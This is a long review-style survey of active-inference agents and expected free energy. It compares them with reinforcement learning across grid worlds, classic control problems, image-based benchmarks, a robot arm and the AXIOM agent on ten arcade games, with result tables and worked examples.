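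However, the equation needs a finite table, and beliefs are continuous. In the test environment, an agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid with two food sources, each full or empty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote round each belief to a multiple of 0.1, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. With 25 positions and 31 energy levels, the table has about 94,000 entries. Ten food sources would need 11^10 combinations of beliefs, about 26 billion, before counting positions. The exponential growth is now in the number of hidden variables instead of the horizon. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) considers exact dynamic programming generally impractical over continuous, high-dimensional beliefs. It instead optimises a short fixed sequence of actions and plans again after each step, which brings back the weakness of fixed plans.

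When the grid agent chooses actions almost deterministically, it settles beside one food source and rarely visits the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it only one preference, to avoid starving, and observations are clear only at the food sources, so the position beside the food has both low risk and low ambiguity. More random choices make the agent travel further but shorten its life. An agent built to keep as many future paths open as possible moved between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an EFE agent of similar lifespan. Minimising ambiguity can therefore keep an agent where it already sees well instead of sending it to find out what it doesn't know.

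### EFE beside reinforcement learning

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls EFE "a fairly universal objective function", because its terms also appear in other theories of good behaviour. Removing preferences reduces it to the design of informative experiments, while removing information gain leaves only expected reward. The table compares EFE with three approaches from reinforcement learning.

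| Approach | Outcomes | Information | Balance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation over beliefs | Expected reward | Valued as far as it leads to more reward | Follows from the rewards |
| Reward plus exploration bonus | Expected reward | Bonus for rare states, prediction errors or information gain | A weight, often tuned for each task |
| Control as inference | Expected log-preference, plus a reward for random actions | No term | None |
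| EFE | Expected log-preference | Information gain about states and parameters, in nats | The scale of the preference prior |

The preference term is a reward in different notation. Setting the reward to ln p̃(o), or the preference prior proportional to e^reward, converts one into the other. Dividing all rewards by 10 leaves a reward maximiser's choices unchanged, but it makes an EFE agent weight information ten times as heavily relative to reward. Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that the scale of the preference acts as an exploration weight. They do report that one scale worked on four control problems for an agent that learns its own model, whereas the best weight for a competing method's exploration bonus changed from problem to problem. EFE thus replaces a tuning parameter with a scale that may need less tuning, but the theory doesn't set its value.

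Control as inference is the method most similar to planning by EFE. It treats success as an observation, with a probability that rises with reward, and infers which actions would have led to it. Standard inference is then too optimistic. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 1, and a gamble pays 2 or −2 with equal odds. Inference weights each action by the average of e^reward, which is 2.72 for the safe action and ½(e² + e⁻²) = 3.76 for the gamble. The agent gambles 58 per cent of the time, although the gamble is worth 0 on average, because assuming success also means assuming good luck. The planning correction removes this error and leaves expected reward as the objective. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues show that subtracting the entropy of the predicted states then gives risk, and that adding the terms for ambiguity and novelty gives full EFE.

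Exploration bonuses are an older solution to the same problem, and some already use information gain. De Vries concedes that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and support exploration, and says the difference is whether these are added separately or are parts of one objective. An algorithm's behaviour depends more on the size of the bonus than on where it comes from. Kandemir and Çelikok compare EFE with bonuses based on confidence intervals, which reinforcement-learning theorists use to prove limits on regret, the total reward an agent loses while it learns. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks like 1/√N, but the information gain from another try shrinks like 1/N. After 10,000 tries, the error has fallen to about a hundredth of its initial size and the information gain to a ten-thousandth.

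An agent that had bad luck with the best action may therefore stop trying it while its estimate is still wrong. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments this happens with a fixed probability, however long the agent runs, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain fixes this, and the loss then grows only with the square root of time. That guarantee is no better than the one for methods that use confidence intervals.

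These are worst-case results for small, discrete environments. In the same setting, Kandemir and Çelikok also find that information gain has an advantage when someone chooses new goals in response to the data the agent has collected. Bonuses tailored to one reward function can then fail badly, whereas the corrected information gain still works because it does not depend on the goal. The advantage extends to agents that set their own goals as they learn, but Kandemir and Çelikok note that older confidence bounds that ignore the reward also have it.

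## Active-inference agents with neural networks, measured against reinforcement learning

The planners in the previous section were given the structure of their world and had at most a few parameters to learn. A robot or a game-playing program more often starts with a neural network whose weights are random. Since 2018, researchers have built active-inference agents that train such networks, an approach called deep active inference, and have compared some of them with reinforcement learning.

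### What changes when the agent learns its model

An agent that learns its world model has to find a useful set of hidden states, learn how its actions change them, and discover which states produce the observations it prefers. All its data come from its own behaviour. A sparse reward, which is constant everywhere except near the goal, gives the agent no guidance until it has reached the goal once. Information gain should help most here, because it gives the agent a reason to go somewhere new.

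Information gain is harder to compute for a neural network than for a small discrete model, where the agent can hold a distribution over each parameter and update it by counting. A standard network has a single value for each weight, so the agent cannot measure how much another observation would reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The network is also often overconfident about inputs unlike its training data, which an exploring agent needs to recognise as unfamiliar. If actions are continuous, the agent also cannot list every possible plan.

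### The first deep agents

Most early agents dealt with these difficulties by dropping some or all of the expected free energy (EFE). In 2018 Kai Ueltzhöffer trained a policy network, which maps states directly to actions, on the free energy of past observations and did not use EFE. Beren Millidge's 2020 agent used one network to choose actions and another to predict future EFE, much like the policy and value function of an actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. Contrastive active inference, which Pietro Mazzaglia and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses an image of the goal as the preference and has no information-gain term.

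Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, kept the information gain about the model's parameters but replaced EFE with the divergence between predicted and preferred futures. Their world model is an ensemble of networks. The agent plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them. On Mountain Car, where a weak engine means the car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, this agent performed optimally within a single episode, while a version without the information term usually failed. On Cup Catch, where random actions are enough to find the reward, the term made little difference. On a simulated running robot, the agent also exceeded the performance that soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method without a world model, reached after 100 episodes. SAC needs much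 more data than that, so this result mostly shows the benefit of having a model.

Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, estimated every term of expected free energy (EFE) by sampling. They represented uncertainty about the weights by switching off random units, and used a tree search to choose among discrete actions. A "habitual" network learned to imitate the search and guided it towards promising branches. In a task of sorting shapes on a screen, the agents explored more than a version that only maximised reward, but collected about the same reward. In a rerun of the published code, reported in *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), the agent solved at most 84.1 per cent of the task.

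*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) concluded that no earlier agent fully implemented the theory, and rebuilt such an agent one component at a time alongside a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, had already concluded that active inference maps fairly directly onto existing deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. The thesis claimed better exploration as active inference's main practical advantage, so a fair test has to check whether the information terms help an agent that learns its model from scratch.

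### A planner that keeps the information terms

Nuijten and de Vries ran such a test in November 2026. Their world model has two networks, one for the dynamics and one for the observations. Each computes a set of features, and a last linear layer turns these into a prediction. The agent learns one value for every weight in the feature layers but keeps a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer. For the dynamics, the model is

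s_t = s_{t−1} + Wᵀφ(s_{t−1}, a_t) + noise

where φ is the vector of features, a_t is the action and W contains the uncertain weights. Because the prediction is linear in W, the agent can update its belief about W as in ordinary Bayesian regression, and the information that the next state would provide about W has an exact formula:

information gain = (d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ), where S = (αI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

Here d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, α is the precision of the prior over the weights, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of all transitions so far.

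If α is 1, d is 3 and the feature vector has length 1, then φᵀSφ is 1 before the agent has any data, and the gain is 1.5 × ln 2 = 1.04 nats. After 99 transitions with the same features, φᵀSφ is 0.01 and the gain is 0.015 nats. A transition whose features are orthogonal to these still has a gain of 1.04 nats, so the agent prefers to try it. The calculation is very fast, but it covers only uncertainty about the last layer, so it misses any uncertainty about whether the features themselves are right.

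A similar formula gives the information gain about the observation weights. A plan's score is the expected negative log-preference minus both gains, summed over the steps. Ambiguity drops out because the model assumes the same noise in every state. The usual EFE counts only the information that observations carry, so it lacks the gain about the dynamics. That term comes from one of the epistemic priors that de Vries's group had added to the free energy. The agent therefore keeps all the terms of its designers' version of EFE, but in these tests they reward only learning about the weights, not finding out a hidden fact such as which arm of a maze contains the food.

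At every time step the agent plans as follows:

1. Take the previous plan, shifted by one step, and a fresh plan as starting points.
2. Simulate 16 trajectories of 40 steps, each with its own random draw of the last-layer weights.
3. Backpropagate the score through the simulated trajectories and the world model, and adjust the planned actions by gradient descent. Repeat this ten times.
4. Keep the better of the two plans, carry out its first action and observe the result.

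The agent has no value function or policy network, so it computes each action from scratch. Its planned actions can respond to the simulated state, which is an advantage over fixed plans. But its belief about the weights stays the same throughout a simulation, so the plan cannot account for what the agent would learn along the way.

### Four control problems in ten episodes

Nuijten and de Vries chose four classic problems in which the system starts at rest at the bottom and must build up energy by swinging. The agent must hold a pendulum upright, raise the tip of a two-link arm (the acrobot) above a line, balance a pole on a cart, or drive a car up a hill. The reward is about −6.9 almost everywhere and rises to 0 at the goal. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, and each run lasted ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps. The new agent used the same settings on all four problems.

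The closest baseline is PETS, which plans with an ensemble of five networks and the cross-entropy method. A second version of PETS adds an exploration bonus for disagreement within the ensemble, using the best of four bonus weights for each problem. MBPO uses a learned model to generate short simulated experiences and trains a policy on them. The table gives the average share of steps in the goal region during the tenth episode.

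| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acrobot | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cart-pole | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Mountain car | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

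The full agent is clearly ahead on the pendulum and the cart-pole. On the acrobot, it repeatedly swings the tip above the line but never balances it there. The mountain-car scores are a weak measure of control, because a car that passes the hilltop rolls to the edge of the track and stays in the goal region without further effort. Random actions therefore score 0.32, and the difference between the full agent and PETS with the bonus is not statistically significant.

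Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful seeds, but they changed their measure after the runs because random actions met the acrobot's success criterion in most episodes. Counting successes leads to the same conclusion on the pendulum and the cart-pole, where the full agent succeeded with all ten seeds and PETS plus the bonus succeeded with three. On the mountain car and the acrobot, the results depend on the measure. In larger samples of 20 seeds, the full agent succeeded on the mountain car with all 20 and PETS plus the bonus with 10, a significant difference. On the acrobot, the counts were 20 and 18.

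### How much of the lead comes from the information terms

Without the information terms, the agent scores zero on three problems, which is worse than acting at random. If the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan the agent can simulate has the same preference score, so gradient descent cannot improve the plan and the agent stays near its starting point. On the acrobot, it visited 0.2 per cent of the cells in a grid over the possible states, compared with 17 per cent for the full agent. These results show that the information terms make this planner explore, but not that information gain works better than other exploration methods, because the planner has no other effective source of exploration.

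The full agent also explores less as it learns, as it should. After one episode on the pendulum, the median information gain about the dynamics was 0.038 nats in parts of the state space the agent had visited and 0.105 nats elsewhere. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed about 0.03 nats per step, compared with a preference of nearly 7 nats for being at the goal. In longer runs of 100 episodes, performance remained stable or improved.

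The cart-pole result shows that part of the lead over PETS does not come from the information terms. Random pushes often swing the light pole through the upright position, so an agent sees the goal without exploring. The version without information terms scores 0.89 there too, more than twice as much as PETS. That advantage must come from the world model, the planner or the training schedule. Nuijten and de Vries gave the networks in PETS 64 units per layer instead of the published 500, to match their own. They also had PETS plan 25 steps ahead instead of 40, and retrain once per episode instead of every 100 steps. These differences may have affected the other three comparisons as well. The study did not test the new planner with the disagreement bonus, which would have separated the effect of information gain from that of the planner.

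The information terms also do not help when the reward already points towards the goal. With a reward that increased steadily towards the upright position, the agent without these terms succeeded with every seed on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. PETS succeeded with six of ten seeds on the pendulum and seven of ten on the cart-pole, not significantly fewer than the full agent's ten and nine.

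The balance between preference and information was fairly easy to set on these problems. The agent succeeded with all six seeds on each of three problems when the information gains were multiplied by any of the tested values from 0.1 to 1. With a factor of 10, some runs kept exploring instead of holding the goal, and only four seeds succeeded on the pendulum and two on the cart-pole. The best weight for the PETS bonus ranged from 0 on the cart-pole to 10 on the pendulum.

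### Obstacles to larger problems

Nuijten and de Vries write that their results "do not show a method that scales". The main obstacle is that every 100 steps the agent retrains its feature networks on all the data collected so far. An observation that contradicts the model has no effect on planning until the next retraining. The agent could update its belief about the last layer after every observation with little computation, but Nuijten and de Vries have not tried this.

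On larger problems, the balance will probably shift toward exploration, because information gain grows in proportion to the number of hidden dimensions d, while the preference for the goal stays at about 7 nats. In the example above, an unfamiliar transition gave 1.04 nats with three dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions it would give 347 nats, and the agent might never stop exploring. The planner also double-counts information when its plan stays in an unfamiliar region, as the EFE planner did in RockSample.

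The four problems were simple in other ways. Each observation was two to six numbers, and the agent, like PETS and MBPO, received the reward function instead of having to learn it. When Nuijten and de Vries placed walls close to the cart, no method succeeded with any of six seeds. Their model assumes smooth motion, and steps with collisions made up 18 per cent of the data but accounted for 62 per cent of the error in the cart's predicted speed. The baselines are also several years old and do not include DreamerV3.

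### Distributional Active Inference on larger benchmarks

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 19 continuous-control environments, including soft robots, four-legged walkers and five tasks in which the agent sees only images. They write that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". They attribute this to the need to learn and simulate a world model, and try to get the benefits of active inference without one.

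DAIF extends distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of an agent's future reward instead of the average. It learns this distribution through its quantiles. For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.9 and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.1, so the best prediction is the value that 90 per cent of outcomes fall below. DAIF adds an encoder that gives each combination of state and action a probabilistic representation, including an uncertain estimate of how noisy the future reward is. It gives prediction errors less weight where the expected noise is high, much as precision weighting does in predictive coding.

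Akgül and colleagues derive DAIF from a variational bound, but they state that it has no explicit EFE objective and no separate information term. They argue that the standard treatment of preferences, when analysed as a causal intervention, makes the hidden states independent of the preferred observations. The objective then reduces to predicting observations, obtaining preferred outcomes and keeping actions random. The return distribution replaces the world model, and the final version for continuous control also drops the reward for random actions, because adding ordinary noise to the actions worked better. They attribute DAIF's exploration to the remaining uncertainty about the noise.

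The table shows each method's average rank by final performance, so lower is better. DTD3 is the same agent without the active-inference component, DSAC is a leading distributional method, and DRND is designed for exploration and DrQ-v2 for images.

| Benchmark | Environments | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoGym (soft robots) | 7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | – |
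| DeepMind Control | 7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | – |
| DeepMind Control from images | 5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DAIF has the best average rank on all three benchmarks and takes only about 12 per cent more time than DTD3. But rank does not measure the size of an improvement, and on the soft robots DAIF's lead over DTD3 is small compared with the variation between runs. A smaller test supports the explanation that the encoder helps by grouping similar states. In a grid world where only one combination of the two coordinates mattered, DAIF still reached the goal as the grid grew, while a purely distributional method and a model-based one failed. When the grid had no such structure, the methods performed about equally.

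This is the strongest benchmark result among recent agents labeled active inference, and the agent that achieved it uses the least of EFE. The result supports the idea that variational methods can lead to better reinforcement-learning algorithms, but it provides no evidence for planning by EFE.

### Reaching distant goals with successor representations

An agent that plans 40 steps ahead cannot plan all the way to a goal 200 steps away. Nuijten and de Vries tried stacking several agents, each setting goals for the one below, but in preliminary tests a third level failed to learn within 100 episodes. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) uses a two-level hierarchy and avoids searching through long plans.

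A successor representation is a table M in which the entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′ from state s, with later visits counting for less. For example, if a corridor leads from A through B to C and each step multiplies the weight of a visit by 0.9, the entries for A are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If the only reward is 10 at C, the value of A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward moves to B, the value of A becomes 9, and the agent can calculate this without learning anything new about the corridor. Dayan introduced successor representations to reinforcement learning in 1993. Rangarajan and Rao replace the reward of each state with its one-step expected free energy (EFE).

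They then group states with similar entries in M and learn a routine for moving from each group to the next. In a building, these groups usually correspond to rooms, so the agent plans a route through the rooms and uses the routines to carry out the individual steps.

| Task | Hierarchical agent | Same method without hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Winding 9 × 9 grid | Reliable after about 750 episodes | About ten times as many episodes to reach the goal |
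| Mountain Car | 8 planning steps | 105 planning steps |
| Small maze with continuous movement | 4 planning steps | 135 planning steps |
| Large maze with continuous movement | 6 of 6 goals | 0 of 6 goals |

The hierarchy clearly helps, but the method does not use neural networks. Rangarajan and Rao divide continuous spaces into cells, 100 for Mountain Car and about 736 accessible ones for the large maze, so the table would quickly become too large in higher dimensions. The only reinforcement learning method they compare against is Q-learning, a basic one, and only on grid worlds. It learned the winding grid faster than the agent without a hierarchy but more slowly than the hierarchical one. It also had to relearn whenever the goal moved, whereas both successor-based agents adapted immediately. That ability comes from Dayan's technique and does not depend on EFE.

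In every task in the table, the agent can see its exact state, so there is no information to gain and EFE reduces to expected reward. The agents also learned how the world works by exploring at random, so information gain did not guide them. EFE made a difference only in a separate grid where one of five rooms had very noisy observations. The agent took a longer route to avoid that room, and returned to the short route when the noise fell to the level of the other rooms.

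### Working from images

Most of these tests give the agent only a handful of numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, released in October, that offers both kinds of input. It is a simplified version of the video game Pong in which a bat has to catch one falling ball. In the hardest of its three scenarios, the ball falls at an angle and at an unknown speed. The agent receives either four numbers or a small greyscale image, with eight levels or types of noise.

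Kaul and colleagues' agent updates its belief by minimising variational free energy, then scores 300 random plans and carries out the first action of the best one. The main runs omit the information-gain term because the agent already has an accurate model of how the ball and the bat move. This reduces expected free energy to the expected negative log-preference for a collision. In a separate demonstration, they added an unknown friction to the bat and restored the information-gain term. The agent's estimate of the friction started at 0.25 and converged to the true value of 0.35, but the demonstration did not include a version without the term for comparison.

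The only baseline is a hand-written controller that calculates where the ball will land. With long planning horizons and enough plans, the active-inference agent performed better under heavy noise. No reinforcement-learning agent was tested, although such agents learned to play the original Pong from images years ago. The image-based agent used a separately trained network to convert each image into the four numbers. It performed worse at higher resolution, catching 83 per cent of balls with images of 16 by 16 pixels and 33 per cent with 64 by 64 in the hardest scenario without noise. With the strongest speckle noise, it caught about one ball in ten at every resolution.

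The planner also needs a lot of computation. It simulates 300 plans of 100 steps at each of 150 time steps, which takes 4.5 million passes through the model for a trial representing two and a half seconds of play. The experiments with images ran on four graphics processors for three days. Kaul and colleagues suggest sampling plans more cleverly or training a network to replace part of the search.

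Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, reduced this computation enough to control a real robot arm from camera images. The arm moves coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and opens or closes the pot's lid. Its world model uses slowly changing hidden states to represent task progress and faster ones to represent immediate changes. The model learns from human demonstrations by minimising a modified free energy. A second network compresses each sequence of 50 movements into one of 64 abstract actions, and a third predicts the result of each abstract action directly. Evaluating all 64 actions this way takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds when the world model simulates every step.

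The active-inference robot succeeded in 70.7 per cent of 164 trials. A diffusion policy, a diffusion model that generates movements instead of images, succeeded in 24.4 per cent. The robot's success rate fell to 51.2 per cent without the separate slow and fast states, and to 37.2 per cent without the network that predicts in a single jump. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with more varied demonstrations, the two methods performed almost equally overall, with success rates of 37.5 per cent for active inference and 34.8 per cent for the diffusion policy. The active-inference agent was much better at opening and closing drawers but never switched a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6 per cent of trials.

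In this robot, EFE includes the preference for a goal image and the information gain about hidden states, but not the information gain about the model's weights. Fujii and Murata did not measure success without the information term, so their comparisons support the hierarchy and the abstract actions more than they support EFE. They tested exploration separately by closing the lid, so the robot could not see whether the pot contained a ball. With a strong preference for the goal image, moving the visible ball had a lower EFE than opening the lid. After they weakened the preference by a factor of one million, opening the lid had the lower EFE. Someone has to change this setting by hand, and they did not test whether looking into the pot helps the robot complete a task.

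## AXIOM: an agent that grows its own Bayesian model

Most of the agents in the previous section use neural networks of fixed size and train them by backpropagation. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) presents an active-inference agent that uses neither. The agent learns simple arcade games from screen pixels by sorting what it sees into clusters, and it adds a cluster whenever the existing ones explain an observation badly. The team worked at VERSES AI, where Friston was chief science officer.

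### Renormalising models, the forerunner

AXIOM's way of growing a model goes back to *From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024). The paper's renormalising generative models are stacks of small discrete models. The lowest level groups neighbouring pixels and turns recurring patterns within each group into states. The next level treats the states of several groups as its own observations, and so on upwards. A state at a higher level sets the starting point and path of the states below it, so one state can represent a sequence of events. The name comes from the renormalisation group in physics, which replaces a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest. Friston and colleagues applied these models to handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, music and Atari-like games. They reported no benchmark results, explaining that "this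 is not a machine learning paper", but called it "self-evident" that their methods generally need less data than existing ones.

Two years later, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), including Friston, rebuilt the method in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* because the original code left many details implicit. They show that the published equations average the logarithms of probabilities, while the code takes the logarithm of the average. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the equations give −1.20 and the code gives −0.69. They released an open Python version but left benchmarks to future work, so it remains unclear how these models compare with neural networks. AXIOM also adds structure as data arrive, but it replaces the discrete states with continuous clusters and comes with a benchmark.

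### From pixels to a prediction

AXIOM consists of four mixture models, each made up of clusters. For every frame, the agent does the following:

1. Find the objects. The image has 210 by 160 pixels, and five numbers describe each pixel, three for its colour and two for its position. AXIOM explains every pixel as a draw from one of up to 32 Gaussian clusters, called slots. A slot's centre gives an object's position and colour, and its spread gives the object's width and height.
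2. Identify their types. A second mixture sorts the slots by colour and shape into up to 32 types. Two red squares get the same type, so whatever the agent learns about one applies to the other.
3. Match the situation. A third mixture has up to 5,000 clusters of situations. A situation combines an object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of the nearest other object, the agent's action, the reward, and the way the object moved next. The agent finds the clusters that resemble the current situation and reads the expected reward and motion from them.
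4. Move the objects. A fourth mixture holds up to 500 linear rules of motion, which all objects share. Each rule has the form x_t = D x_{t−1} + b plus noise, where x contains an object's position, velocity, colour and size, and a counter for how long it has been out of sight.

Suppose a ball is at height 10 and falls 2 units per step. In open space, the agent matches the ball's situation to a rule that adds the velocity, −2, to the height, which gives 8. When a paddle is just below the ball, the agent matches a different situation, whose rule reverses the velocity. A series of linear rules can thus describe a curved or broken path, as long as the agent switches between them at the right times.

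Other researchers have built object-based world models without active inference. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, such models work well on new combinations of objects, but not every scene divides cleanly into objects, and modelling every pair takes much more computation as the number of objects grows. AXIOM reduces this computation by modelling each object's interaction with only the nearest object within a set radius. With 32 objects, it models at most 32 interactions instead of 496 pairs, but it misses events that depend on three objects at once.

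### Adding clusters and merging them

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. For each cluster c, AXIOM computes ℓ_c, the expected log probability of a new observation y under that cluster. The observation joins the best cluster if

max_c ℓ_c ≥ ln p₀(y) + ln α

and otherwise starts a new cluster. Here p₀(y) is the probability of y under an empty cluster, for which only the prior counts, and a larger α makes the model grow more readily. Suppose the only existing cluster has mean 0 and variance 1, the empty cluster has mean 0 and variance 100, and α is 0.1. An observation of 1 has a log probability of −1.42 under the existing cluster. The threshold is −5.53, so the observation joins the cluster. An observation of 4 has a log probability of −8.92 against a threshold of −5.60, so it starts a new one. Statisticians have long used a random version of this rule, the Chinese restaurant process,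 for mixtures with an unknown number of components. In their experiments, Heins and colleagues gave each mixture a fixed threshold as a setting.

With this rule, the agent can learn from a single event, such as losing a point when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen. But the resulting cluster covers only the spot where the ball landed, and over thousands of frames the agent collects many near-duplicate clusters. AXIOM merges them with Bayesian model reduction, a technique that Friston and colleagues developed for comparing models of brain-imaging data.

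Every 500 frames, AXIOM samples up to 2,000 of its situation clusters, looks for pairs that predict each other's data well, and tries to merge them one pair at a time. The merged cluster gets the statistics of both, minus one copy of the prior, which would otherwise count twice. AXIOM undoes the merge if it lowers the ELBO for predicting the reward and the next motion. It computes this ELBO on samples from its own model, so it needs no stored frames.

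Merging two clusters can improve the evidence. Suppose the agent lost a point once at the bottom left of the screen and once at the bottom right, and its prior treats every probability of a penalty as equally likely. Two separate clusters each give their one observation a probability of 1/2, so the evidence is 1/4. A merged cluster gives the first penalty a probability of 1/2 and, after updating on the first, gives the second a probability of 2/3. The evidence rises to 1/3, so the clusters merge. If the ball had reached the bottom right without a penalty, the merged evidence would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which is less than 1/4, and the clusters would stay separate. After a merger, the new cluster also covers the space between the two spots, so the agent expects a penalty along the whole bottom edge.

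### Why AXIOM needs no backpropagation or replay

A deep reinforcement-learning agent usually stores its past frames and trains on them repeatedly. A gradient step on a new frame changes weights the network also uses in old situations, and replaying old frames keeps the network from forgetting them. In AXIOM, a new observation mainly changes the cluster it joins. The agent can update that cluster without the old observations, because a few summary numbers contain everything relevant. If nine observations had a mean of 2 and the tenth is 3, the agent can compute the new mean, 2.1, from the count, the old mean and the new observation.

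This works because the clusters use Gaussian and categorical distributions with conjugate priors, so the posterior has the same form as the prior. The natural-gradient update that Khan and Rue use for neural networks then reduces to a weighted average of old and new statistics. Heins and colleagues call AXIOM gradient-free, meaning that it doesn't backpropagate derivatives through a network. It still minimises variational free energy, with one round of coordinate updates per frame. AXIOM never changes its linear rules of motion after creating them.

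In exchange, AXIOM can represent far fewer kinds of worlds than a neural network. It treats an object as a patch of one colour with a width and a height, and it cannot learn new visual features such as texture. Its designers chose which features describe a situation. VERSES AI's *AXIOM*, a blog post by the developers, suggests a hierarchy of slots for more complicated images, in which a car would consist of wheels, a body and windows. The post includes one example, from a game with multicoloured objects, but the published scores come from games with single-coloured shapes.

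### How it chooses an action

AXIOM plans by expected free energy, using predicted reward in place of the log-preference. At every step, it samples 512 plans of 32 actions each with a variant of the cross-entropy method and simulates each plan three times, so choosing one action takes about 49,000 simulated steps. A plan's score is its predicted reward plus 0.1 times the information it should provide about the situation clusters. Clusters the agent has rarely visited provide the most information. (The paper describes the information term as a bonus, but its formula for expected free energy has the wrong sign and would make the term a penalty.) The agent then carries out the first action of the best plan. It has no value function to estimate rewards beyond the 32 steps.

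### Ten games and two baselines

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they built with help from a language model. Bounce resembles Pong, and Impact resembles Breakout. The player crosses an eight-lane road in Cross, catches falling bombs in Explode, and collects coins while avoiding dogs in Gold. Players gain a point for each success and lose one for each failure. Each agent played 10,000 steps, which VERSES says is about 12 minutes of human play. Heins and colleagues repeated every run with ten random seeds.

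The two baselines, DreamerV3 and BBF, are both strong at learning from little data. BBF is a reinforcement-learning agent without a world model. The table gives the mean total reward and the standard deviation across seeds. The last two columns show AXIOM without the information term and AXIOM without merging.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information gain | No model reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
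| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 |
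| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 |

AXIOM starts with no clusters and no pretrained network, yet it has a higher mean than both baselines in six games and ties with one of them in two others. Its lead is largest on Gold and Hunt, where the baselines had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps.

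Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matches or beats both baselines in every game, but in their table both baselines have higher means on Cross and Drive. A rough calculation from the standard deviations suggests that BBF's lead on Cross and DreamerV3's lead on Drive could be chance, but that DreamerV3's 41-point lead on Cross and BBF's 12-point lead on Drive are too large for that. AXIOM also did not learn every game well. Aviate, Drive and Jump appear to have only penalties, so its scores there mean that it crashed once every 111 to 204 steps on average.

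The baselines may still be able to learn games like Gold and Hunt. When Heins and colleagues extended the runs to 100,000 steps, BBF matched AXIOM on Hunt, and both baselines improved on Gold but levelled off below AXIOM's score. DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress on Hunt, which is odd for an agent that does well on so many other tasks, so its settings may not have suited the game. The baselines also received smaller images, as in their published designs, while AXIOM received every frame at full resolution.

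### Size and speed

AXIOM ended up with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On one A100 processor, AXIOM takes 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan, depending on how many plans it considers. DreamerV3 takes 221 milliseconds to update and 823 to plan. BBF is the fastest, at 135 milliseconds per step in total, because it does not plan.

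According to Heins and colleagues, a run of 10,000 steps takes AXIOM about 30 minutes, but their times per step imply 45 minutes with the fewest plans and 92 minutes with the 512 plans they used for the main results. They could have saved much of this time by using 64 plans, because performance did not differ significantly between 64 and 512. Updating the model takes longer as the number of slots increases, so crowded scenes would slow the agent down.

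### Where the advantage comes from

The version without information gain has a higher mean than the full agent in eight of the ten games. Except on Cross and Drive, the differences are about as large as the spread between seeds, or smaller, so they do not prove that the term hurts performance. The term is not the source of AXIOM's lead, though, because without it AXIOM has a higher mean than both baselines in nine games, compared with six for the full agent.

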